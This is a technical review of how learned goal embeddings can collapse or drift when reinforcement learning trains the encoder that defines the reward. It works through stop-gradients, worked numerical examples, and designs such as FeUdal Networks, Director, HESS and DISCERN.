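# Collapse of goal embeddings when reinforcement learning trains the encoder that defines the reward

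## Learned goal distances and how training can shrink them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

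In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy takes a goal as a second input and the reward depends on that goal, so one policy can serve many tasks. For example, a robot arm that has practised pushing a puck to many spots on a table can push it to a new spot when a user supplies a photograph of the puck there. The simplest rule rewards the agent only when it achieves the goal, but Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such a reward gives the agent no guidance along the way. They describe the usual remedy, which is to map the current state and the goal into a common space and use the negative distance between them as the reward.

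Raw pixels make a poor space for this, since two photographs of nearly the same scene can differ in most of their pixels. Designers therefore use an encoder, a neural network that turns an observation, such as an image, into a vector. The vector that the encoder gives for the goal observation is the goal embedding. A latent-distance reward rises as the embedding of the current state nears the goal embedding. With e for the encoder, s for the state and g for the goal, a common form is the negative Euclidean distance:

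r(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

A reward equal to the negative distance between the state and goal embeddings has a maximum of zero. Another form of reward is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which has a maximum of 1 when they point the same way. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, also lists a yes-or-no version that gives a reward of 1 whenever the distance is below a fixed threshold.

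Recent methods still use rewards of this kind. *GoalLadder* (2025) rewards an agent for reducing its Euclidean distance to the embedding of a goal image that a vision-language model has rated highly. *GORDON* (2026) averages the embeddings of the final frames of several demonstrations and rewards nearness to that average. It adds a classifier that estimates whether the agent has reached the goal, because states that fail the task can also lie close to the goal embedding.

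When the reward depends on the distance between the state and goal embeddings, an agent can raise it by moving toward the goal. Training can also raise it by changing the encoder so that the embeddings move closer together, even if the agent stays still. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder maps different observations to the same or nearly the same vector, making every state look like the goal. A milder effect is reward drift, in which the same state later earns a different reward because the encoder has changed, whether or not it has collapsed. Few published studies demonstrate a goal distance collapsing under reinforcement learning. The reasons to expect it come largely from mathematical derivations and from measurements of collapse in related kinds of training.

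### Policy, critic and the stop-gradient

Many of these agents train two networks on the reward. The actor is the policy. The critic, also called the value function, estimates the return that the agent will collect from a given state, or from a given state and first action. In Q-learning and its relatives the critic Q learns by reducing a squared error,

½ [Q(s, a, g) − (r + γ Q(s′, a′, g))]²

where a is the action, s′ the state that followed and a′ the best next action. The part in round brackets is the target: the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of everything after it. This quantity is the critic loss. The actor loss falls as the policy's actions earn a higher estimated return. "RL loss" covers both.

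Gradient descent reduces a loss in small steps. Each step computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate scales these changes. By default, each step updates every trainable network used to compute the loss, including the encoder if it was used.

A stop-gradient prevents that. In JAX, a software library for machine learning, the operation returns its input unchanged, and differentiation treats the result as a constant. JAX's tutorial *Higher-order derivatives* gives a small example. A linear critic has weights (0.1, −0.1, 0), and the agent moves from state (1, 2, −1) to state (2, 1, 0) with a reward of 1. The critic values the two states at −0.1 and 0.1, so with no discounting the target is 1.1 and the error is 1.2. With a stop-gradient around the target, the update is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2). Without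 it, the update is (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2), which lowers the value of the later state and so moves the target down toward the estimate. Gradients can change a reward that depends on trainable weights in the same way.

A shared encoder both computes the reward and supplies the input to the policy or value function. Sharing saves computation, but it can also let the RL loss change the reward by updating the encoder. An encoder is detached from a loss when a stop-gradient prevents that loss from updating it. Some systems compute the reward from a target encoder, a copy that lags behind the trained encoder.

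### An encoder with its own loss

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, built RIG, a system that trains its encoder separately from reinforcement learning. The encoder is part of a variational autoencoder (VAE). It compresses an image into a distribution over short vectors, and a decoder rebuilds the image from a vector sampled from that distribution. The VAE's loss is the decoder's error in rebuilding the image plus β times a measure of how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard Gaussian. Nair and colleagues set β to 5. RIG uses the mean of the distribution as the embedding.

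RIG first collects images with a simple exploration policy, 100 for a simulated reaching task and 10,000 for the harder simulated tasks, and trains the VAE on them. It then samples goal vectors from the VAE's learned distribution and practises reaching them. For each stored transition, it encodes the states, often swaps in a different goal, and uses the negative Euclidean distance between the encoded state and the goal as the reward in the critic loss. The RL loss trains the actor and critic, while the VAE loss alone trains the encoder, so the encoder is shared but detached from the RL loss.

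Nair and colleagues use a VAE because it supplies practice goals, a compact input and a well-shaped reward. Its loss also protects against collapse, though they don't list this as a reason. A constant encoder would give the decoder the same input for every image, so the reconstruction error would rise. An ordinary autoencoder would resist only the merging of states, because its decoder could reverse a uniform shrinking by scaling the vectors back up. The VAE adds noise to its vectors and penalizes an encoder that makes the noise very small, so shrinking the vectors would lose information too.

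Rewards can still drift in RIG. As the policy improves, it visits places that the first images did not cover, so the system fine-tunes the VAE every few episodes on a mixture of old and new images, which changes the distances. RIG also stores its goals as vectors, so a goal encoded before a round of fine-tuning may be compared with states encoded after it. In one ablation, Nair and colleagues skipped the pre-training and trained the VAE every 3,000 environment steps on whatever the policy had seen. The agents still learned good policies, far better than those learned with an untrained VAE. Drift of this size evidently did not ruin learning, though the experiment measured final distance to the goal and did not isolate the effect of drift.

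In their robot experiment, a real arm learned to push a puck to a target from about 25,000 samples. The team could not track the puck's position automatically, so they plotted progress using the latent-distance reward itself. That curve would also rise if the encoder were shrinking distances, but measurements made by hand confirm that the arm learned the task. Over 15 test runs, the puck stopped an average of 4.5 cm from its target, against 14.9 cm for a baseline that compared pixels.

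### Four routes to a smaller distance

Four mechanisms can shrink a learned goal distance. The first three can do so without the agent getting better at its task, and the fourth can shrink the distance by more than the agent's improvement warrants.

- (a) Attached reward: an RL loss contains the distance, and no stop-gradient stands between the distance and the encoder. Gradient descent can lower the loss by changing the encoder.
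- (b) Shared layers: the RL loss treats each reward as a fixed number, but it trains layers that the reward computation also uses. The next reward comes from the changed layers.
- (c) Constant solution: a separate loss trains the encoder, and an encoder with constant output minimizes that loss.
- (d) Policy data: a separate loss trains the distance on examples that the policy supplies, so a change in behaviour changes the distance.

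An RL loss can directly push distances down only if its gradient flows through the reward into the encoder. Ordinary code blocks that gradient, often unintentionally.

The reason lies in how policy-gradient methods compute their updates. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, treat the general case in which a parameter θ affects both the probability p of an outcome x and the score f of that outcome. The gradient of the expected score then has two terms:

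E[ f · ∂ log p / ∂θ + ∂f / ∂θ ]

The first term of the gradient makes high-scoring outcomes more likely and needs only the value of the score. The second changes the score of an outcome that has already happened. Standard policy-gradient code computes only the first, because it receives the reward as a plain number from a simulator or a memory buffer. Q-learning code also treats the reward as a constant when it reads rewards from a buffer or wraps the whole target in a stop-gradient. If θ includes the encoder's weights, leaving out the second term means that the update doesn't follow the true gradient of the measured return. This is useful to a designer who wants the agent to reach the goal, because the second term can raise the score without changing the outcome. The second term returns if a programmer computes the distance inside the differentiated loss and forgets the stop-gradient.

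Backpropagation through a learned dynamics model can create a gradient path from the reward to the encoder by design. In Dreamer, introduced in *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), a world model predicts how compact states change with each action, and the policy trains on imagined sequences. Gradients run from predicted rewards and values back through the imagined states to the actions. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026) uses the same technique to update its policy. A stop-gradient on the reward would remove much of the policy's learning signal, so the reward has to stay differentiable. If that reward is a distance between embeddings, the gradient passes through the encoder's output on its way to the actions.

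Gradients can pass through a network without changing its weights, however. Dreamer holds the world model fixed while the policy learns, and *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which describes Dreamer's successor, states that the actor and critic gradients do not affect the model's representations. The protection thus depends on which weights the optimizer may update. If the actor loss updated all the weights together, perhaps to allow end-to-end training, it could change the reward too.

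### A collapse in one dimension

The attached reward is easy to follow with numbers. The example below is arithmetic, not an experiment. Let the world be a line and let the encoder multiply a position by a single weight w, so that e(s) = w·s. The agent stands at 2 and the goal is at 10. Their embeddings are 2w and 10w, the distance between them is 8w, and the reward is the negative square of that distance:

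r = −(8w)² = −64w²

Suppose the loss is −r = 64w², gradients flow through it to w, and the agent does not move. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 128w. With a learning rate of 0.001, each update subtracts 0.128w from w, multiplying w by 0.872.

| Updates | w | Distance between embeddings | Reward | Real distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 8.00 | −64.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.872 | 6.98 | −48.7 | 8 |
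| 5 | 0.504 | 4.03 | −16.3 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.254 | 2.03 | −4.1 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.065 | 0.52 | −0.27 | 8 |
| 21 | 0.056 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 8 |

If the system counts the goal as reached when the distance between embeddings drops below 0.5, it does so at step 21, while the agent is still at position 2. Other states later count as successes too, and by step 39 they include a position 100 units from the goal.

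The weight never reaches exactly zero, so the reward still ranks states correctly, and standing at 9 earns more than standing at 2. But the advantage of 9 over 2 falls from 63 to about 0.2 in those 21 steps, and any fixed movement penalty or exploration bonus would soon outweigh it. A reward that depends on a fixed distance threshold fails sooner and more completely.

Blocking the gradient only on the goal's side does not fix this. If the goal vector stays at its original value of 10 while w remains free, gradient descent still drives w toward 5, where position 2 encodes to 10 and again matches the goal. An encoder that could also add a constant could map every position to 10.

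In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) corrupted the yes-or-no reward of a simulated arm. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes were marked as failures, but its performance dropped sharply as the rate of failures marked as successes rose. A collapsed encoder with a threshold reward marks every failure as a success. Lin, Baweja and Held also trained autoencoder and VAE rewards alongside the agent and saw policies settle on states that scored well without achieving the goal. This differs from collapse because the policy finds states where the encoder is already wrong. Those encoders learned from their own reconstruction losses, and the reported results do not show that they collapsed.

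### A critic loss that collapse brings to zero

The one-dimensional example used a loss that falls directly as the reward rises. A critic loss is no safer with an attached distance reward, even though it is designed to make predictions accurate.

When the critic loss given earlier uses the reward r = −‖e(s′) − e(g)‖, an encoder that gives the same vector for every observation makes every reward zero, because the distance between any two states is zero. If the critic also outputs zero everywhere, the error for any transition is 0 − (0 + γ·0) = 0. The loss is a square and cannot be negative, so a collapsed encoder with a zero critic is a global minimum, whatever the task and whatever the agent does. A critic that outputs some other constant v would leave an error of (1 − γ)v. Researchers have proved a related result for successor features, a method that predicts discounted sums of future features.

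A collapsed encoder can minimize the loss, but training may not reach that minimum. In a deterministic environment, the correct value function on an encoder that has not collapsed also brings the error to zero, so both solutions have the same loss. In a stochastic environment, the same action can lead to different next states, so the target varies from sample to sample and even a perfect critic has some error. Collapse gives a lower loss in this case because it keeps the targets from varying, which removes that error.

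Early training also tends to shrink the distances. Many critics begin with outputs near zero while distance rewards are negative, so the loss falls both when the critic learns to predict negative returns and when the distances shrink. In the one-dimensional world, with 8w as the plain distance and a critic held at zero, the loss is 32w². At the same learning rate, each step multiplies w by 0.936, and the distance falls below 0.5 at step 42. A real critic would also be changing, so the outcome would depend on whether the critic or the distance adjusts faster.

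### What cosine similarity prevents

Multiplying both vectors by w leaves the angle between them unchanged, so with cosine similarity the shrinking in the table would not increase the reward. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient of cosine similarity with respect to an embedding is always perpendicular to that embedding. A perpendicular step can only lengthen a vector. For example, a vector of length 3 that moves 1 unit perpendicular to itself ends with length √10, or about 3.16. This result applies to steps taken on the embedding itself, and updates to a network's weights follow it only loosely, but cosine similarity still removes the pressure to shrink.

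The vectors can still turn until they all point the same way. For example, a state that encodes to (1, 0) and a goal that encodes to (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. If training adds the same vector (1, 1) to both, they become (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the cosine rises to 0.8. If it adds (10, 10) instead, the cosine is 0.995. Both vectors are then much longer and the difference between them is unchanged, but the reward is close to its maximum. The critic loss can also reach zero in this kind of collapse, because once every reward is 1, a critic that always outputs 1/(1 − γ) makes no errors.

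Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, measured a similar collapse without reinforcement learning. They trained an encoder to give high cosine similarity to two altered versions of the same photograph, with a stop-gradient on one side of the comparison. When they removed the stop-gradient and kept everything else, including normalization, the loss quickly reached its minimum of −1 and the spread of the normalized outputs fell to zero. A classifier trained on the embeddings scored 0.1% on ImageNet, which is chance level for its 1,000 image categories, compared with 67.7% when the stop-gradient was in place. The loss only rewarded agreement between two views of the same picture, yet the embeddings of unrelated pictures also became identical. An attached goal reward directly pulls the embeddings of different states together, so there is little reason to expect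 cosine similarity to prevent collapse there.

### Routes that leave the RL loss detached from the reward

With shared layers, route (b), the RL loss adjusts the layers to suit the policy or critic, and the reward drifts up or down as a side effect. This could create a feedback loop. Distinguishing two states of equal value does little to reduce a critic's loss, so training may let their embeddings merge. Merged embeddings earn equal rewards, which brings the states' values even closer together. This is a theoretical argument, and the strength of the effect depends on what else trains the layers. *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018) computes the reward from the policy's own visual features, so its reward could in principle drift this way.

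The constant solution of route (c) can arise without reinforcement learning. If a world model is trained only to predict the next embedding from the current one, and nothing else constrains the encoder, it makes no errors when every embedding is the same. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, lists the current remedies: a slowly moving target network with a stop-gradient, a penalty on embeddings that vary too little, a penalty that pushes their distribution toward a Gaussian, and contrastive losses, which push unrelated observations apart. Hu's own contrastive loss trains the encoder to pick, from B candidates, the state that the agent actually reached. A constant encoder can only guess, which gives a loss of log B. Hu proves that constant encoders are not local minima if any encoder places reached states closer than average, because small changes from a constant encoder toward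 that one lower the loss. None of Hu's runs collapsed.

Preventing collapse does not guarantee a useful distance. In one of Hu's simulated tasks, the agent can undo a cup's sliding but not its tipping over, and the two outcomes look alike. Encoders protected by three of the standard remedies embedded tipped cups among upright ones, and at forty steps from the goal, planning failed in 38 to 52% of trials.

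Some losses can be solved by giving every state the same embedding, but only under certain rewards. Bisimulation losses train embeddings so that two states lie close together when they earn similar rewards and lead to similar futures. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves that identical embeddings for all states solve such a loss if the reward is always zero. When embeddings collapse, the Euclidean distance from every state to the goal is zero, and so is a reward defined by that distance. A bisimulation loss using this reward would therefore not push the encoder to separate the embeddings again.

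Route (d) is the hardest to call a fault, because the learned distance between two states should fall as the policy gets quicker at travelling between them. Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, trained a network to predict how many time steps separate two states and used the negative prediction as a reward. The training examples came from the policy's own imagined attempts, so the learned distance depends on that policy, as they note. Two states from the same short attempt are at most that attempt's length apart, so a network trained only on such pairs never sees a distant pair and predicts badly for more distant goals. Mendonca and colleagues therefore added pairs from different attempts and labelled them with the largest possible distance. Some of those pairs may really be close together, but this error makes goals seem farther away,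 not closer.

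## FeUdal Networks: a stopped gradient between goals and states

Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits an agent into one policy that sets subgoals and another that acts to reach them. If trainable networks produce both the subgoals and the embedding space they lie in, training can reduce a loss that compares a state with a subgoal by changing the subgoal, as the designer wants, or by changing the state's embedding. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) describe FuN, an early agent that faced this problem. They built it at DeepMind to play Atari games and explore 3D mazes.

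FuN consists of a Manager, which sets the subgoals, and a Worker, which chooses the actions. Both use the same perceptual module, a convolutional network with a final layer of 256 units that turns the screen image into a vector z. Another layer turns z into the Manager's latent state s, and this layer and the perceptual module form the encoder. A recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, takes s as input and outputs a goal g, a vector of length 1 that specifies the direction in which s should change over the next c steps (c = 10 in the experiments). Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a Worker can shift the latent state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point.

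The Worker has its own recurrent network, which reads z and outputs 16 numbers for each available action. A linear map compresses the sum of the recent goals to another 16 numbers, and each action's score is the dot product of its numbers with these. The map has no constant term. If it had one, the map could have learned to produce the same output for every goal, and the Manager would have had no influence.

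The Manager's goals change by this rule:

∇g_t = A_t · ∇_θ cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t(θ))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and A_t is the advantage, the return that followed minus the return that the Manager's critic expected. If ten steps turn out better than expected, the update turns the goal toward the direction in which s moved. If they turn out worse, it turns the goal away. The Worker earns an extra reward for following the goals:

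r_t = (1/c) · Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), summed over i = 1 to c

The Worker's intrinsic reward is the average agreement between each of the last ten goals and the movement since that goal was set. The Worker maximizes the game's return plus α times the return from this intrinsic reward, with α between 0 and 1.

### What a trivial solution would look like

The state s also depends on θ, because the encoder produces it. Vezhnevets and colleagues ignore that dependence when they differentiate the cosine, and add that "this avoids trivial solutions". Ignoring it is equivalent to a stop-gradient on both states. They do not say what the trivial solutions are, but possible ones can be inferred from the formula.

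Suppose the goal is (1, 0), the latent state moves by (1, 3) over ten steps, and the advantage is positive. The cosine between the goal and the movement is 1/√10, or 0.32. The intended update turns the goal toward (1, 3). If gradients also reached the encoder, training could instead shrink the second coordinate of every latent state. Multiplying that coordinate by w changes the movement to (1, 3w), which has a cosine of 1/√(1 + 9w²) with the goal. The cosine is 0.55 at w = 0.5, 0.96 at w = 0.1 and 1 at w = 0, although the goal hasn't changed and the agent has played no better. At w = 0, a movement of (1, −3) would also match the goal perfectly, even though it originally pointed in nearly the opposite direction to (1, 3).

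The embeddings in this example collapse onto a line, not a point. Every movement along the line is in either the same direction as a goal that lies along it or the opposite direction, so the cosine is 1 or −1. If every state had the same embedding, s_{t+c} − s_t would be zero and the cosine undefined. Code that guards against division by zero would typically return 0, so collapsing to a point would gain nothing. Adding one large vector to every embedding, which can push an ordinary cosine reward close to 1, has no effect here because the vector cancels in the subtraction.

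Flattening the space increases the objective mainly when most advantages are positive, as can happen early in training if scores rise faster than the critic's estimates. Once the critic is accurate, positive and negative advantages balance. If the movement (1, −3) had an equally large negative advantage, the two pressures on w would cancel. The encoder could then increase the objective more by placing states that follow positive advantages further along the goal direction and states that follow negative ones further back. The cosines would approach 1 and −1 respectively, the best possible result for the update, even though the goal would be the same in every state. Such a goal would give the Worker no instruction beyond "do well", which it already learns from the game's own reward.

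The stop-gradient also follows from how the update is derived. Vezhnevets and colleagues derive it as a policy gradient by assuming that the direction of movement is distributed around the goal, with a probability proportional to the exponential of the cosine between the two. The update then changes the goal to make good outcomes more probable, and treats the outcomes as fixed data. If gradients also flowed into s, the update could raise the likelihood of an outcome by changing how that outcome is represented.

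### Gradients that still move the reward space

The stop-gradient blocks gradients from flowing directly from the cosine into the states it compares. The Manager's gradients can still reach the encoder through the goal, because the network that produces the goal takes s as input. Taken literally, the instruction to ignore how s depends on θ would block this path too. But Vezhnevets and colleagues also describe the latent space as learned by the Manager, which suggests that some of the Manager's gradients shape it.

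The Worker's policy gradient runs back through its recurrent network to z and the perceptual module. No gradient passes from the Worker to the Manager, so the Worker's gradient does not change the goals or the layer that turns z into s, but it does change that layer's input because the published design has no stop-gradient in front of the perceptual module. This is the shared-layers route, which makes reward drift possible.

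FuN's training method limits the effect. It learns from fresh stretches of play up to 400 steps long and keeps no long-term store of experience, so the encoder that computed a reward is never far out of date. But the Worker's critic still has to follow a reward whose meaning changes.

### The missing ablation

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, FuN solved the first room in under 200 million steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. A recurrent baseline without a hierarchy needed more than 300 million steps to reach 400 points. Vezhnevets and colleagues then changed parts of the design. They plotted the results as curves and gave no table of final scores, so the comparison relies on their rankings.

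| Variant | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-feudal | The Worker's gradients train the goals, with no cosine reward | Much worse than full FuN |
| Gaussian goals | The Manager samples goals around a learned mean and learns by an ordinary policy gradient | Much worse |
| Absolute goals | Each goal is a place in the latent space | Much worse |
| Purely feudal | The Worker receives only the cosine reward | Better than the three above, worse than full FuN |
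| Short horizon | c falls from 10 to 1 | Worse, but less so than most variants |
| Ordinary memory | The Manager loses its special long-memory network | Failed |

They also varied α from 0 to 1 with the other settings fixed. After 200 million steps, a high α was associated with high scores on *Gravitar* and *Amidar*, but in other games the best value could be below 1.

None of these variants removes only the stop-gradient. The non-feudal variant lets gradients flow from the Worker to the Manager, but it also drops the cosine reward, so there is no such reward to inflate. The remark about trivial solutions is therefore a reason for the design, not a measured result.

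The purely feudal variant provides indirect evidence that the latent space stayed informative with the stop-gradient in place. Its Worker never received the game's reward, so it would have learned nothing if the cosine reward had been the same whatever it did. In full FuN, the game's reward could keep the Worker learning even if the latent space had collapsed, so the score might not reveal the collapse.

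*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, gives the Manager's update without noting that the gradient stops at s. Someone who implemented that formula with automatic differentiation could let gradients flow through s into the encoder. FuN is still used as a baseline, for example in *HERAKLES* (2025), which weights the cosine reward at 0.5.

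An experiment outside reinforcement learning comes closer to the missing ablation. Chadha (2026), in *When to Re-Plan*, added a Manager and Worker to a small network that solves grid puzzles by repeatedly updating its hidden state. The slow part of the network emits a direction g every few steps, and the training loss includes λ(1 − cos(Δz, g)), where Δz is the movement of the fast part's hidden state. This term turns FuN's reward into a differentiable loss, and Chadha describes no stop-gradient inside it. Training can therefore increase the agreement by changing both g and Δz, whether or not the resulting direction helps solve the puzzle.

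At λ = 0.05 the extra loss did no harm, and the best setting averaged a puzzle loss of 1.595 over five runs, against 1.640 without subgoals. In a separate comparison at λ = 0.10, the puzzle loss was 1.227 without subgoals, 1.230 with random directions and 1.327 with learned ones. Chadha concludes that the learned directions pull the hidden state toward movements that improve the alignment but don't help with the task. That fits the derivation above, in which two trainable sides can reach a trivial agreement, since random directions cannot adapt to produce one. But the comparison used one run per condition, no condition restored the stop-gradient, and Chadha did not keep the checkpoints needed to examine the hidden states for collapse.

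In one version of this loss, a trainable gate between 0 and 1 multiplies the whole alignment term. In principle, this allows another trivial solution, because training can lower the loss by closing the gate. But the gate also sets how strongly the goal steers the network, so closing it would remove any help the goals provide.

In a follow-up, *A Score Is Not a Policy*, Chadha (2026) trained a trigger that determines when to replace a goal. The trigger takes six measurements as input, including the cosine progress toward the goal. All six are detached, so training the trigger cannot alter the measured progress. In three training runs, the trigger's timing was still less accurate than the best fixed schedule, by 2.05, 0.34 and 0.06 percentage points.

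### Director and the worker near the origin

A reward in a learned space can also fail when the encoder is sound, if the reward formula gives too much reward in some region of the space. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) addresses such a case in Director, a hierarchical agent built on the Dreamer line of world models. Director's world model compresses what the agent has seen into a state of 1,024 numbers, and a separate autoencoder compresses these states into short discrete codes. Every eight steps, the manager picks a code, and the autoencoder's decoder turns it into a full state that serves as the worker's goal.

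Hafner and colleagues found that cosine similarity worked better than Euclidean distance as the worker's reward. Ordinary cosine ignores length, however, so a worker could stay near the origin of the space, where a tiny movement is enough to point in any direction. Their max-cosine reward divides both vectors by the longer of the two lengths:

r = (g/m) · (s/m), where m = max(‖g‖, ‖s‖)

For a goal at (10, 0), a state at (0.1, 0) has an ordinary cosine of 1, while a state at (8, 6) has 0.8. With max-cosine, the first state's reward drops to 0.01 and the second's stays at 0.8. Overshooting also lowers the reward, to 0.5 for a state at (20, 0), so the worker has to match the goal's length as well as its angle.

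This formula closes a loophole in behaviour, but it would not stop the encoder from collapsing. As with ordinary cosine, shrinking every vector would not raise the reward, but giving every state and goal the same non-zero embedding would maximise it. Director is protected, like RIG, because its world model has to reconstruct images. The goal autoencoder sends no gradients into that model and, as in Dreamer, neither do the actor and critic.

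Director's worker receives only the goal reward, so Director's results are a more direct test of that reward than the full FuN's results. Hafner and colleagues note that FuN had to give its Worker the task reward, which in their view made it unclear whether its Manager helped. In their four mazes, a simulated four-legged robot sees through its own camera and earns a reward only while touching the target. Director solved all four, which it could not have done if its goal reward had collapsed.

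Later agents keep the state space and change which goals the manager may choose. *MRS* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2025) keeps Director's max-cosine reward but generates goals with networks that predict the states a fixed number of steps ahead. Sharma et al. warn of a loop in which these networks settle early on a few transitions, the manager repeats them, and the networks then train on nothing else. This would narrow the range of goals even though the state embeddings stay distinct. To prevent it, they add a goal generator that ignores the current state. MRS stayed competitive on most tasks without this generator, so the loop may be uncommon.

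*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) proposes an agent whose worker and manager both gain reward from small distances in a learned subgoal space. The worker's reward depends on those distances, and the manager receives a bonus for choosing subgoals that are easy to reach. If the manager proposed the agent's current position, the agent would earn both rewards without moving, and only the task reward discourages this. Both rewards would also increase if the encoder shrank the space.

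### Keeping the subgoal space still

FuN's stop-gradient does nothing about reward drift. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, criticize earlier agents, FuN among them, for ignoring the stability of the space in which the high-level policy chooses subgoals. Their agent, HESS, rewards the low-level policy with the negative Euclidean distance between the current embedding and the subgoal. The encoder φ has its own loss:

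‖φ(s_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖ + max(0, δ − ‖φ(s_t) − φ(s_{t+c})‖)

The first term pulls neighbouring states together, and a constant encoder would bring it to zero. The second term guards against this collapse by pushing states that are c steps apart to a distance of at least δ. With c = 50, as in the experiments, a constant encoder has a loss of δ, while an encoder that lays a path out in a straight line with neighbours δ/50 apart has a loss of only δ/50.

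HESS then adds a penalty against drift, λ(s)‖φ(s) − φ_old(s)‖, where φ_old is the encoder before the current update. The penalty applies to the 30% of stored examples that already fit the encoder's loss best, so embeddings of newly explored places can still change. In a simulated maze with image input, Li and colleagues plotted the embeddings of five trajectories at several points in training. With the penalty, embeddings near the start barely moved after 250,000 steps. Without it, all the embeddings kept moving, and the correct subgoal from the start shifted from upward in the embedding space at 250,000 steps to rightward at 650,000. A high-level policy that had learned the earlier direction would have been wrong by then, even though the maze had not changed. In the learning curves, the penalty and a matching change in how examples are sampled for training helped more with images than with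 position data.

Stability does not prevent collapse. A constant encoder never drifts, so its stability penalty would be zero. The penalty also compares each update only with the one before, so small changes can accumulate. If an encoder shrank every distance by 1% per update, each distance would be about 37% of its original size after 100 updates. In HESS, the δ term opposes such shrinking.

That term, however, sets no minimum distance between states more than c steps apart. In the U-shaped maze, the start and the goal are close together in the embedding space, although the robot needs many steps to get from one to the other. HESS reduces the problem by choosing subgoals only from the neighbourhood of the current state.

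Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed mapping with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that infers a distribution over possible mappings and assumes that similar states have similar embeddings. They compared their agent, HLPS, with HESS and its predecessor LESSON on a task in which a simulated robot must cross a gap, with random noise added to its position. In their plots, the HLPS embeddings hardly changed after 5 million steps, while those of HESS and LESSON kept shifting and often placed subgoals out of reach. HLPS also placed the start and goal far apart, consistent with the many steps between them.

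The comparison does not overturn the earlier result for HESS, because Wang and colleagues used noise and random start and goal positions, whereas Li and colleagues had tested HESS with fixed positions. Both teams judged stability by looking at two-dimensional plots, and neither main text gives a number for how far the embeddings moved. HLPS had higher success rates, but these reflect the whole agent, so they don't show how much a steadier reward contributed.

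HLPS's low-level rewards can also become outdated as the encoder changes, a problem FuN largely avoids. The HLPS pseudocode computes the reward when the agent collects a step of experience, then stores the step in a replay buffer and keeps training the encoder. Unless the program recomputes the stored rewards, the critic learns from distances based on older versions of the encoder. No gradient can shrink a stored reward, but two visits to the same state with the same subgoal can have different rewards in the same training batch.

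## DISCERN: a reward built on the policy's own visual features

In FeUdal Networks, the Worker's training could shift the reward space because the Worker and the reward space shared some layers. DISCERN (Discriminative Embedding Reward Networks), a later DeepMind agent, goes further by relying on the policy's training to shape most of its encoder. *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, by Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, describes the agent, which learns to reach goal images without external reward.

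DISCERN keeps a buffer of 1,024 observations from its own experience. It draws one at random as the goal, then acts for 50 steps in Atari games or 100 in simulated control tasks. Only the last step earns a reward, which depends on how well the final state matches the goal.

A convolutional network h turns both the current image and the goal image into features. A recurrent network reads these features and estimates the value of each action. A small mapping ξ, a single layer of 32 units, reads the same features and outputs a vector of length 1. The embedding of a state is therefore e(s) = ξ(h(s)), and the reward for ending in state s_T is

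r = max(0, e(s_T) · e(g))

Because both vectors have length 1, their dot product is the cosine similarity. The reward is its positive part.

In this encoder, Q-learning trains h, and the reward learner's classification loss trains ξ. A stop-gradient prevents the classification loss from changing h. But Q-learning still updates h, and every update can change later rewards, as in the shared-layers route (b).

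Warde-Farley and colleagues reuse the policy's features h to avoid training a second convolutional network. They found that this works well provided that the reward learner's loss does not update h. They give two reasons for blocking this gradient. It regularizes the reward learner by limiting how far it can adapt, and it removes the need for a setting to weight the two losses. Neither reason concerns collapse, and removing the block would not obviously cause one, since the classification loss falls when the embeddings of different goals move apart.

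Later work gives some support to the first reason. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma et al., 2021) treats DISCERN as one of a family of methods that train a classifier to infer the agent's goal from the states it reaches. Choi, Sharma and colleagues argue that a powerful classifier can overfit to the nearly random behaviour of an untrained policy, making the reward jagged and hard to learn from. In a small two-dimensional world, they limited how sharply the classifier's output could change with its input. With 20 possible goals, its accuracy rose from 91% to 96%, but with 50 it fell from 83% to 78%. They did not test DISCERN's own block.

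### A game without an opponent

DISCERN's training objective is the log probability that the reward learner assigns to the true goal given only the final state. Warde-Farley and colleagues compare this to a cooperative game between an imitator and a teacher. The imitator is the policy, which is given the goal and acts, and the teacher is the reward learner, which has to pick that goal out of a set of candidates. Both score higher when the final state identifies the goal.

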